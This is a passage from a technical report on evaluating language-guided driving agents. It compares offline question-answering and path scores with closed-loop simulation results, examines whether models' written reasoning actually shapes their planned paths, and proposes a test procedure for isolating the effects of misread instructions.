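| PAI-AV-CoC (naming the cause and the decision) | 2.6 | 41.3 | 3.4 |

The large gain in the last row calls for some caution because the team made PAI-AV-CoC itself, trained its model on the same kind of explanations, written by another Qwen model, and used a third Qwen model as the judge. Alpamayo's low scores are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its score on PAI-AV-CoC may reflect trouble with the required answer format.

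Better answers brought little improvement in planning. In one comparison, training on general and driving questions raised a model's average driving-question score by 6.6 points. But planners trained on top of the model with and without that training differed little in open-loop tests, scoring 7.91 and 7.88 on a scale where a human driver gets 8.13. In closed-loop simulation, an early version of Qwen-Drive-1.0 left the road in 24% of 916 scenarios, compared with 16% for Alpamayo 1.5. Reinforcement learning, in which the planner practised against a score, reduced Qwen-Drive's rate to 12% while the question-answering part of the model stayed fixed.

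Language2Drive reports even worse results. The 4B model had no paired success in CARLA or in the reconstructed scenes, where it carried out none of its 60 instructions. Misreading may not be the main reason, because the model also crashed or left the road in more than half of those 60 runs. But no one could have predicted this result from its question-answering scores.

### When the stated reason and the path disagree

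When a model answers a question with "turn left", whether its car would turn left depends on how closely its path follows its text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, using four VLAs that write out their reasoning before they plan. They kept the camera images the same, changed the reasoning and had the model plan again. In one example, a nudge to the left around a stopped truck became a nudge to the right.

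A model may react to any new wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of the meaning = (change in path after the edit) − (change in path after a paraphrase)

They also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. Changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path much less, and they concluded that the reasoning text is weakly coupled to the driving.

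However, blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect that is small by comparison might still matter on the road. Some of the edits also contradict the picture. For example, a good planner should ignore new text that describes the way ahead as clear while a pedestrian is on the crossing.

The evidence conflicts for one of the four models, Alpamayo 1.5. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a CARLA study called VLADriveBench found that this model's reasoning does affect its actions, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, does not. The two findings may be compatible, because VLADriveBench sorted actions into accelerating, keeping speed and slowing down, and a modest change in the path can move an action from one class to another.

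The result for ORION is less surprising because its planner receives an internal summary instead of the written text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem. If a model derives its text and its path separately from the same visual features, the text can plausibly explain the path without having influenced it.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models what would change if, say, a green light had been red, and for some questions also had them plan a path for the altered scene. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. When planning, the models tended either to overreact or to produce the path they would have chosen for the real scene. A model's accuracy on the questions had no statistical relation to the accuracy of its paths, though ten driving models are too few to rule out a moderate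 one.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen-Drive-1.0's path doesn't always follow its stated reason. Having the model write its reasoning first raised its score on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark, from 87.8 to 88.2. They suspect part of the gain comes from other information the generated text brings into the planner.

Developers may be able to strengthen the connection between a model's answers and its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained with a reward for reasoning that matches its action. Until such training is common, a correct answer is weak evidence about where the car will go, and how weak depends on the agent's design.

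### Misreadings that a question can catch

Static tests are still useful. Anyone can ask a model DriveBench's 1,261 clean questions without running a simulator, and every model gets the same pictures. Closed-loop scores are harder to reproduce, as the differences between LMDrive's published results show. Static tests can also use pictures of situations that are too dangerous to stage with a real car, such as a child stepping into the road.

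Static question-answering tests are most useful for locating a fault. When an agent misses a left turn in a rollout, it can be hard to tell whether it overlooked the junction, misunderstood the sentence or steered badly. Separate questions about the same picture can often narrow down the cause. The questions in the table are invented, but they are based on the kinds of misreading described earlier in the report.

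| Misreading | A question that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Direction | The picture has an arrow on each exit. "The passenger says 'turn left'. Which arrow?" |
| Referent | "Which opening is the second exit?", with the petrol-station entrance among the options |
| Order | "The passenger says 'First visit B208, then go to F206.' Where should the car go now?" |
| Timing | After a short clip: "The passenger wants to merge after the silver van. Has it passed yet?" |
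| Missing detail | "Turn right here", with two openings in view and "ask which one" among the options |

As in Language2Drive, the examiner should repeat the direction question with "go straight on" and give credit only if both answers are correct. Blacking out the picture would show whether the model needs it to answer, and trying a second wording would show whether the model depends on a particular phrase.

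The timing question covers only part of the problem. A model may correctly answer that the van has passed and still begin to merge two seconds late.

Questions of this kind cannot reveal whether an agent's planner ignores the instruction. The VLM could pick the correct arrow every time even if the car followed the same path whatever the passenger said.

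## Whether offline scores predict closed-loop performance

A model's score on a test with fixed pictures might predict how well it drives, even though the test can't show where the car would go after a wrong answer. This could mean that models with higher scores drive better, which would let a developer choose between them without running a simulator. It could also mean that training a model to score higher makes it drive better.

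Question-answering scores are based on text answers, while open-loop trajectory scores are based on a planned path in a recorded scene. A finding about one may not apply to the other, because many planners with good path scores produce no text.

Much of the evidence consists of correlations. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares two rankings of the same n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

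Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The coefficient ρ is 1 if the two rankings have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

### Driving after training on questions

The most favourable evidence comes from MetaVQA, a benchmark that Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA*. It consists of multiple-choice questions about traffic scenes in which numbered boxes mark the vehicles and obstacles. Some questions are about an object's distance or heading, and others are about consequences, such as where the car will end up if it turns left for 1.5 seconds at 10 to 30 mph.

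The team trained four open VLMs on these questions. Each model then drove a car in the MetaDrive simulator without any training in driving. Every half-second it received a front-camera image, the car's speed, the distance and direction to the destination, and a list of permitted actions. It chose one, and the simulator applied a fixed amount of steering and acceleration until the next choice. Half of the 120 scenarios came from nuScenes recordings, and in the other half another vehicle tried to run into the car. Leaving the road ended the run.

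Each cell gives the result before and after training on the questions.

| Model | Correct answers | Route completion | Runs that left the road | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 53.9% → 79.2% | 61.5% → 66.7% | 58.3% → 44.2% | 36.7% → 30.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 50.0% → 75.7% | 52.9% → 63.2% | 65.8% → 55.8% | 48.3% → 26.7% |
| InternVL2-4B | 50.7% → 71.9% | 25.9% → 61.4% | 85.0% → 50.0% | 22.5% → 31.7% |
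| InternVL2-8B | 59.2% → 82.0% | 63.7% → 65.7% | 58.3% → 51.7% | 32.5% → 36.7% |
| Always straight ahead | | 59.2% | 58.3% | 35.8% |

All four models completed more of the route after training and left the road less often. Comparing each model with itself before and after training gives better evidence than a correlation between unrelated models. The gain probably doesn't come from learning the answer format, since at least three of the four gave valid answers to more than 99% of the questions before training. But no comparison group was trained on questions about something else, so it's hard to tell how much the driving content mattered.

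After training, the collision rate fell for two models and rose for both versions of InternVL2. The 4B version's rate probably rose because its runs lasted longer. Before training, it left the road in 85% of runs, which gave it less time to hit anything. The 8B version had collisions in five more scenarios out of 120, which could easily be chance.

The improvements look smaller beside the last row of the table. A car that always drives straight ahead completes 59.2% of the route, and the four trained models beat it by only 2 to 8 points. InternVL2-8B gained 23 points on the questions but only 2 in route completion. (According to the published table, the always-straight car also finished 12.7 metres from its destination on average, while the best trained model finished 27.9 metres away. Since the car completed less of the route, one of these figures may be wrong.)

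Across the eight versions, before and after training, the rank correlation between correct answers and route completion is 0.83, while the correlation with collisions is only −0.17. For these models, the question score therefore predicted progress fairly well but safety hardly at all.

The questions were unusually close to the driving task. Some were about the effects of turning or braking, the kinds of action the models later had to choose, and many of the training pictures came from the same simulator. Questions about the number of pedestrians, for example, might not help as much.

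MetaVQA's driving test also makes navigation easy. The program recalculates the distance and direction to the destination every half-second from the car's current position, so x in the control-loop formula changes at every step. A model that goes straight when it should have turned left soon gets an updated direction. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would perform if it had to act on one sentence for a long time.

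### Question scores and robot arms

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang and colleagues found a less consistent link between a VLM's general question-answering ability and the performance of the arm controller built on it. They tested nine such controllers on CALVIN's five-task chains, LIBERO's long tasks and SimplerEnv, a simulated test for arms that learned from recordings of a real robot.

| VLM in the controller | CALVIN, tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv success | LIBERO-Long success |
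|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma-2 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| Kosmos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

They used Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It was 0.84 on CALVIN, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, came last on CALVIN and first on SimplerEnv. (The paper also puts it first on LIBERO, but the table has Qwen3VL-2B slightly ahead.)

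With only nine models, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for SimplerEnv runs from about −0.83 to 0.40, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. On LIBERO, seven of the nine models scored between 43% and 47%, so there was little variation for any score to predict.

The strong correlation on CALVIN has a different weakness, which is that it depends heavily on a rough adjustment to three models' ability scores. For the Qwen models, the ability score is an average over 18 benchmarks. The team had results on only four for the PaliGemma models and one for Kosmos-2, so they averaged those and lowered the result to allow for the missing tests. These three models also did worst on CALVIN. Among the four Qwen3 models, the smallest did best.

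Extra training on questions didn't improve the arms' performance. The team tried seven kinds of extra training on two Qwen2.5-VL models, mostly with questions about space, pointing or robot tasks. Training on 667,000 questions about robot recordings raised one model's score on that dataset's own test by 60%, but the arm then completed an average of 3.76 CALVIN tasks, down from 3.86. All seven variants did worse than the original models, by 0.01 to 0.18 tasks. With 1,000 chains per result, each average has a standard error of about 0.05, so most of these drops could be due to chance. A useful improvement is still unlikely, at least on CALVIN, the only test the team used for these variants.

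Zhang and colleagues' results may differ from MetaVQA's because, after the question training, they retrained every part of their models on robot demonstrations. This may have overwritten what the models had learned from the questions or made it redundant. The MetaVQA models drove by answering multiple-choice prompts, so anything they had learned from the questions could directly affect their actions.

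Training on images and text first still helps. When the smaller Qwen2.5-VL controller started from random weights, it completed only 1.38 tasks. But vision seems to be the limiting factor. Keeping the vision encoder fixed during robot training lowered the same controller's average by a whole task, while keeping its word embeddings (the vectors that represent the words) fixed lowered it by 0.007. In another test, the team first taught a vision encoder to help predict robot movements from real pictures and then kept it fixed. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. These differences probably have more to do with turning pictures into movement than with interpreting instructions.

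### Questions during the rollout

Ordinary question sets contain pictures from competent driving. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Drive-VL*, put the questions into the rollout instead, so that a model also has to answer them after its own mistakes. The test works like this:

1. At regular intervals, CARLA sends the VLM the current view, either as a camera picture or as a map from above.
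2. The VLM answers questions about matters such as traffic signs, braking and lane changes.
3. A rule-based program called DriveCommenter works out the correct answers for the same moment from the simulator's internal data.
4. In its final answer, the VLM picks a direction, such as TURN_LEFT or FOLLOW_LANE, and a speed command, such as STOP. A controller carries these out, and the next questions concern the situation that results.
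5. After the run, a language model grades the answers under fixed rules, and Bench2Drive's usual measures score the driving.

DriveCommenter has rules for situations that are rare in an expert's recordings. If the car has left the road, the correct answer is to steer back when a point on its route is nearby, and otherwise to stop and wait for help. A car in the wrong lane should return when it is safe, and a car facing the wrong way may need a U-turn. The listed cases don't include a car that has turned into the wrong street but is otherwise driving correctly.

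An ordinary question set measures something like the error rate on the expert's states, which is ε in the bounds by Ross and colleagues, while *Bench2Drive-VL* measures something closer to ε′, the error rate on the states the agent reaches itself.

The researchers compared two ways of asking. In the chained version, earlier answers become part of later questions. The answer about traffic signs goes into the question about the speed limit, for example, and that answer goes into the question about braking. In the unchained version, the model answers most questions separately, but still chooses its command after describing the right action in words. These are the results for Qwen2.5VL-3B with camera pictures:

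| | Chained | Unchained |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to change lane | 81.81 | 75.04 |
| Whether to brake | 62.94 | 57.67 |
| The right action, in words | 69.69 | 58.07 |
| The command that steers the car | 46.51 | 51.03 |
| Driving score | 42.24 | 58.93 |

Chaining raised six of the eight question scores, but the driving score fell by almost 17 points. The score for the steering command, the only answer that affects the car, also fell. So the model got better at describing the situation but worse at choosing what to do.

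This example is striking but weak evidence. Jia, Shao and colleagues don't state the number of routes, but all twelve success rates for the tested models are either 0% or 20%, which suggests about five. With five routes, an 83-point difference on a single route is enough to produce a 17-point gap in the average, and one early crash could cause that difference.

The other results don't show a consistent effect of chaining. It lowered the driving score in three of six comparisons and raised it in the other three. The study concludes that chaining made driving worse, which is true on average across the three models, but most of the average loss came from Gemma3-4b. That model's score fell from 37.53 to 15.04 with camera pictures and from 49.52 to 9.46 with maps. With chaining, it also invented speed limits, and its score on the speed-limit question with camera pictures fell from a perfect 100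 to 19.34.

The twelve configurations can also show which questions go with good driving. Calculated from the published tables, the rank correlations with the driving score are:

| Question | ρ with the driving score |
|---|---|
| The command that steers the car | 0.85 |
| The right action, in words | 0.22 |
| Whether to brake | 0.08 |
| Whether to change lane | 0.02 |

The high value in the first row is unsurprising, because that answer controls the car and its reference answer comes from a program that completes every route with a perfect score. The other three values suggest that a model can describe a situation well without acting well in it. They come from only three models, each in four set-ups, so they are not conclusive.

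The models' question scores are also hard to compare because, unlike in a static test, each model's driving determines which images it sees. A car that creeps along an empty road gets different questions from one stuck behind an obstacle. InternVL3-2B often drove extremely slowly, which may have made some of its questions easier.

The controller's defaults make it harder to draw conclusions about misreadings from the driving score. If the VLM's answer contains no usable direction, the car continues along its planned route, and if it contains no usable speed command, the car keeps its speed. A model that produces nonsense at a junction can therefore still take the correct exit, and this counts toward its driving score. Target points similarly kept the cars on their routes in Jaeger and colleagues' experiment.

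A similar test, *Bench2ADVLM*, uses a second, general-purpose VLM to convert the driving model's commands into control actions for the car. Across 220 ordinary routes and 220 threatening scenarios, driving VLMs showed limited closed-loop performance, though the conversion could have caused some of the errors.

### Planned paths and driving scores

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving models with the same offline prediction error could drive very differently. They also found that choosing better test data and error measures made offline results more informative about driving performance.

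The usual offline measure is displacement error, the distance from the recorded path. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that two paths can have about the same displacement error even if one is smooth and the other involves needless hard braking. The direction of an error also matters, since a path one metre to the left of the expert's may still be in the lane, while a path one metre to the right may hit a parked car.

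*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later findings. Dauner and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving, and the best open-loop entry in that year's nuPlan challenge drove poorly in closed loop. Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a small network could match the best displacement errors on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or traffic. In most recorded moments the car keeps moving as it was, so a prediction based on its current motion is usually close.

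The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that displacement measures alone give limited evidence of safe driving.

To see whether newer path scores do better, Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for planners that other teams had tested both offline and on Bench2Drive. They first compared displacement error with driving score for seven planners and reported ρ = −0.36, which is not statistically significant. The correlation should be negative, because a lower error should go with a higher driving score. The figures in their table give about −0.14 instead. With seven planners, only a value beyond about −0.79 would be significant, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate relationship. Even so, UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7, while Hydra-NeXt had an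 error of 0.92 metres and the highest driving score, 65.9.

They then tested the main score of NAVSIM, a benchmark that assesses a four-second path for safety and progress. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, so this is still an open-loop test. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC covers collisions that are the planner's fault, and DAC measures whether the car stays on the drivable surface. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures how much time the car leaves before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress. The table gives these scores for the eight planners with results on both benchmarks.

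| Planner | Progress (EP) | NAVSIM score (PDMS) | Driving score on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rankings agree closely. SafeDrive is third by NAVSIM score and fifth by driving score, and four other planners differ by one place each. The squared differences add up to 8, so

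ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (8 × 63) = 0.90

The NAVSIM score puts three of the 28 pairs of planners in the wrong order. It is less reliable among the top five planners by NAVSIM score, where ρ is 0.60. Driving scores in CARLA also vary by about five points between runs of the same planner, and most of these results come from single runs.

The two correlations, −0.36 and 0.90, come from mostly different planners and from different versions of the driving score. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both. The NAVSIM score ranks these three correctly, and displacement error ranks them in exactly the reverse order. This fits the study's conclusion, though three planners is a very small sample.

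Wang, Jiang and colleagues say SafeDrive does poorly in closed loop because it is too cautious, scoring well for safety offline but losing points in closed loop for driving too slowly. Two facts in the same study make this doubtful. They describe the version of the driving score in this table as recording slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. SafeDrive also made more progress offline than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. Caution might still cause timeouts or leave the car stuck in traffic, but the study doesn't include the individual runs that could confirm this.

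They also suggest a "snowball effect", in which a car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. This is a plausible example of how errors compound, but the study only compares totals.

Offline scores may be more useful for comparing versions of a single design. In 2025, researchers at Waymo found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as they increased data and computing power within one family of models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note that this relationship did not hold across different designs. A team improving its own planner might therefore learn more from offline scores than someone choosing between unrelated planners.

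### Why a correlation can't reveal misreadings

None of these studies tested an agent with two different instructions in the same scene, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether the offline test detects misreadings. The table gives an invented example with four agents and two possible sets of results for paired success, the measure You et al. use for opposed instructions.

| Agent | Question score | Driving score | Paired success, case 1 | Paired success, case 2 |
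|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 0 | 40 |
| D | 90 | 85 | 0 | 20 |

In both cases, the question score ranks the agents in the same order as the driving score, so ρ is 1. But all four agents in the first case ignore their instructions, and in the second case the agents with the best question scores are the worst at following instructions. Recording only the question and driving scores would not distinguish these cases.

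An agent can ignore its instructions and still get a good driving score if the controller supplies the route, as in *Bench2Drive-VL*, or if the road leaves only one sensible way to go. Better perception would then raise both the offline score and the driving score, because a model that recognises pedestrians and traffic lights gives better answers about them and hits fewer things, whether or not it understands "turn left".

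Path scores can be nearly as blind. Suppose the recorded driver turned left, but the planner goes straight on along an open road, smoothly and without endangering anyone. Even if it gets no credit for progress, its NAVSIM score for that scene is

PDMS = 1 × 1 × (5 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 12 = 0.58

The planner still gets at least 58% of the available points after taking the wrong road. Averaging over all the other scenes would make the drop in score even smaller, as it does with question sets.

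A low correlation is just as ambiguous. A question set could detect every misreading and still fail to predict driving scores if all the models compared misread equally often, or if collisions cause most of the differences in their scores. VLM4VLA's flat results on LIBERO show that a correlation can disappear when the models perform alike.

Average scores for each model are too coarse to show whether offline answers predict driving errors. A better check is to compare, at each junction, whether an agent answers correctly about the instruction and whether it then takes the right exit. Two agents can each get 90% of the answers and 90% of the exits right, but one may make both kinds of error at the same junctions while the other makes them at different junctions. A passenger could use only the first agent's answers to tell where the car was about to go wrong. *Bench2Drive-VL* already stores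 the answers from each run, so it could support this check if the questions included a passenger's instruction and the controller no longer followed the route by default.

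## Designing a closed-loop test that isolates a misreading

To measure the effect of a misreading, a test has to establish that the agent misread the instruction, let the car keep driving, and compare that run with one in which someone corrects the mistake. No published driving benchmark appears to do all three. Most steps in the procedure proposed below come from existing tests, but the restoration experiment that follows it seems to be new to driving.

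### The procedure

1. Choose a scene in which two opposed instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight on", are both safe and feasible. Start every run with the same positions, traffic and random seed, and give the agent no target points or turn commands.
2. Write at least three wordings of each instruction, and add runs with no instruction.
3. When the instruction arrives, pause the simulator and ask the agent what the passenger wants.
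4. Let the agent drive, and record the first moment at which the car departs from the requested manoeuvre.
5. After a wrong turn, keep the run going for a fixed time instead of ending it 30 metres off the route.
6. Have a program judge from the car's movements whether it reached the right place, in the right order and at the right time.
7. Repeat every combination several times.

Testers often have an expert program drive a task to confirm that it is possible, but a failed expert run is weak evidence that the task is impossible. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine at the edge of a lane in CARLA and always left at least 2.32 metres free. The rule-based expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD, a camera-based agent, passed it cleanly in 20 of 36. Testers also need to check the scene with the simulator's physics running. Seven of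 the paper's 23 candidate roadside objects passed every check made without physics, then tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once it started.

The question in step 3 needs some care, because it could change how the agent drives. When Jia, Shao and colleagues put questions inside the rollout, some answers became part of the model's later inputs. Here the agent should answer in a copy of its state that the tester then discards. If the instruction was "turn left", the answer and the manoeuvre together suggest what happened:

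| Agent's answer | Car's manoeuvre | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | The agent followed the instruction, or left was its default |
| Straight on | Straight on | The agent misread the instruction |
| Left | Straight on | The planner ignored the instruction, or the car couldn't make the turn |
| Straight on | Left | The answer and the path came from separate processes |

The run with the opposite instruction checks whether the agent makes a default manoeuvre regardless of what it is told. If the agent can't answer questions, the tester must infer from its manoeuvres alone how it read the instruction.

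The threshold for a departure must be larger than the simulator's own variation. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that positions in repeated CARLA runs could differ from their average by up to 59 centimetres. A reasonable rule would be to mark the departure at the first of several consecutive frames in which the car is more than a metre outside the range of paths from successful runs. For "merge after the silver van passes", the departure is in timing, so the program should record when the car began to merge and where the van was at that moment.

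Recording the attempt separately from the result also helps isolate a misreading. Bulat and colleagues do this in a test where they narrow the gap between two parked cars in steps until it closes. One curve shows the probability that the agent tries to get through, and another shows the probability that it gets through without contact. BridgeDrive, a planner without language input, tried at every width but avoided contact only when the gap was at least about 2.90 metres wide. In an instruction test, if a car told to "turn left" enters the left-hand road but clips the kerb, the error is in its driving rather than its interpretation of the instruction.

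### Correcting the mistake after a set delay

Matched runs can show that a misreading lowered the score, but not why the losses continued after the first wrong turn. The agent may still have been acting on the misreading, it may have been on a road that its instructions didn't describe, or its stored images may have misled it. Different corrections would help in each case.

The experiment starts with runs in which the agent took a wrong turn. At set delays after the first departure, say 0, 2, 5 and 10 seconds, the tester splits the run into branches:

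- In one branch, the agent gets no help.
- In another, it gets a correct instruction for the car's current position, not a repeat of the original one.
- In a third, the simulator moves the car to the correct road just past the junction, in its lane and at a normal speed, and the original instructions continue.
- The last branch makes the same move but also clears the agent's stored images.

If a new instruction is enough to correct the driving, the car can recover once it knows where to go. If only moving the car helps, it can follow the route but can't find its way back to it. If the car still drives badly after being moved, but drives well once its memory is cleared, it has a problem like the one Hou and colleagues found in a navigation robot.

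Moving a car abruptly could itself confuse an agent, whose memory would then contain two different streets. The tester should therefore make similar moves in runs without a misreading and measure how much this lowers the score.

All the branches must start from the same moment, since an agent that misreads an instruction in one run may not misread it in the next. In one of Bulat and colleagues' tests, repeated CARLA runs matched exactly until a collision. If the car hasn't hit anything, a tester may therefore be able to recreate that moment by replaying the run. The tester can discard any replay that differs from the original.

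Some agents misread instructions too rarely to test this way, and others ignore them. For these agents, a scripted driver could take the wrong turn and then hand over control. This would show how a wrong turn affects each agent's later driving, but not how often the agent would make one.

### An invented example

Suppose a route has ten instructions, and the score is the number that the car carries out at the right places on the route. An agent normally carries out 90% of them. The table compares runs in which the agent got the third instruction right with runs in which it misread that instruction.

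| Run | Average number carried out |
|---|---|
| Third instruction correct | 9.1 |
| Misread, no help | 3.1 |
| Misread, correct instruction after 2 seconds | 5.1 |
| Misread, correct instruction after 10 seconds | 4.1 |
| Misread, car returned to the route at once | 8.1 |
| Misread, car returned to the route after 10 seconds | 7.1 |

Let M be the average score. The total loss splits into two parts:

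total loss = M(correct) − M(misread, no help) = 9.1 − 3.1 = 6.0

first error = M(correct) − M(misread, returned at once) = 9.1 − 8.1 = 1.0

consequences = M(misread, returned at once) − M(misread, no help) = 8.1 − 3.1 = 5.0

The agent failed to complete one instruction because it missed the turn, and five more because it was on the wrong road. Giving it a correct instruction after two seconds let it complete two of those five, but doing so after ten seconds let it complete only one. Returning the car to the correct road after ten seconds let it complete four. The remaining failure might come from a collision during those ten seconds or from misleading images in the agent's memory, and the branch with a cleared memory could help tell which.

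In this example, the agent carries out 90% of the later instructions after an immediate return to the route, which is its normal rate. The misreading therefore made later failures more likely only while the car was off the route. If the rate had stayed below 90% after the return, the error would have had a lasting effect on the agent.

### Which results to report

| Result | How to calculate it | Why it matters |
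|---|---|---|
| Instruction success | Share of runs that pass the checks of place, order and timing, with paired success alongside | Shows whether the car did what the passenger asked |
| Route completion | Share of the planned route driven, with the reason each run ended | Shows how much of the journey the error cost |
| Infractions per kilometre | Separate rates before and after the first departure | Doesn't improve just because a run ends early |
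| Recovery rate | Share of misread runs back on the route within, say, 60 seconds | Separates agents that make the same number of mistakes |
| Worst wording | Success with the least successful wording, measured again in new runs | An average can hide one sentence that nearly always fails |
| Route length | All of the above, grouped by the number of instructions | Shows whether failures per instruction rise on longer routes |

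The worst wording needs new runs because the lowest of several noisy results is usually too low. If eight wordings all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets 25 runs, the lowest measured rate will average about 46%.

Tests can also understate the effect of wording when an agent usually fails, because an instruction that fails under every wording counts as consistent. In the CARLA part of Language2Drive, SimLingo carried out only 15 of 128 instructions with at least one wording. Changing the wording altered the result for 9 instructions, which is 7% of the full set but, as You and colleagues point out, 60% of those SimLingo could carry out.

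### Run-to-run variation and sample size

Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed, twice with exactly the same command. The driving score was 53.7 in some runs and 32.2 in others. A single pair of runs with different wordings could therefore differ by 21 points even if the wording had no effect.

Averages over many routes are much steadier than scores on a single route. *Bench2ADVLM* repeated each experiment ten times on 220 routes, and the standard deviation of the average driving score was between 0.56 and 0.84 points in the main results. This is consistent with large swings on individual routes. A route that scores 53.7 half the time and 32.2 the other half has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the average of 220 such routes has a standard deviation of 11/√220, or about 0.7 points.

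Wang, Jiang and colleagues quote a standard deviation of five points for the average score over 220 routes, which is more than independent variation between routes can produce. A score between 0 and 100 has a standard deviation of at most 50, so the average of 220 independent scores has a standard deviation of at most 3.4. Something that affects many routes at once, such as a difference in set-up, would have to contribute.

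The load on the computer can affect the results. In the 2021 study of CARLA's determinism, positions stayed within a centimetre of their average only when the computer used no more than 75% of its capacity and the run stopped at the first collision.

If the agent is newly trained, training also adds variation. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated an experiment in the MetaDrive simulator, and the rate of catastrophic runs changed by 7 to 8 points at each of three difficulty levels. *MOVER* (2026) addresses this by comparing methods across three training seeds, with 220 routes for each.

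Even a large test can leave a substantial drop in doubt. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of 200 independent runs with the original wording and 50% of another 200 with a new wording. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.0495

The ten-point fall is therefore only 2.02 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points. The tester needs about 385 runs with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of this size.

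Matching the starts can reduce that number. Suppose that 15% of 200 matched starts succeed only with the original wording and 5% only with the new one. The fall is still ten points, but the standard error is now

√((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²) / 200) = 0.031

and the fall is 3.2 standard errors. The gain depends on how often matched runs have the same outcome, and a collision that unfolds differently each time will reduce it.

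Most runs should go to new scenes, because repeating a scene adds less information about junctions in general. For example, if 200 runs consist of ten runs in each of 20 scenes, and the outcomes within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much of this information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36 independent runs. Some repeats are still necessary to find out how reliable the agent is in one scene.

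### Controllers that follow the route

A controller can hide a model's misreading by steering the car round the correct corner anyway. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller does something close to this. It calculates one steering angle from the model's planned path and another from the next target point on the route, and under certain conditions it uses the second. In some scenarios it does so in more than half of all frames.

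They removed this feature and tested two planners, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A dummy that ignored the cameras, drove at a constant speed and steered towards the target points scored 48.57. Ten routes are a small sample, but UniAD's fall is very large, and the dummy's score shows how much an agent can earn without using the cameras. An instruction test should include a similar dummy and be designed so that the dummy fails.

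The test program can also make an agent appear to misread an instruction. In Bench2Drive's recorded training data, the target point was a median of 4.94 metres ahead of the car, but when UniAD was evaluated, the median was 64.6 metres. The turn command comes from the same place on the route as the target point, so it can change too early. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues illustrate a car that receives "turn right" too soon, starts to turn, and then receives "straight" at the junction. A tester who logged only the intended command would wrongly attribute the error to the agent.

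Converting a driving model's text into controls can also introduce errors. In *Bench2ADVLM*, when the model that did this conversion was changed from LLaMA-3-8B to LLaVA-1.5-13B, DriveLM's success rate fell from 10.45% to 5.00% and its driving score rose from 38.79 to 42.06, although DriveLM itself had not changed. A tester should therefore check the driving model's text before attributing a wrong turn to that model.

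### Scoring rules that change the ranking

UniAD and VAD also show how much a ranking can depend on the rules. These are their driving scores on Bench2Drive's 220 routes:

| Rules | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Slow driving lowers the driving score | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| Slow driving counts separately | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| No replacement of the model's steering, and closer target points | 37.6 | 46.2 |

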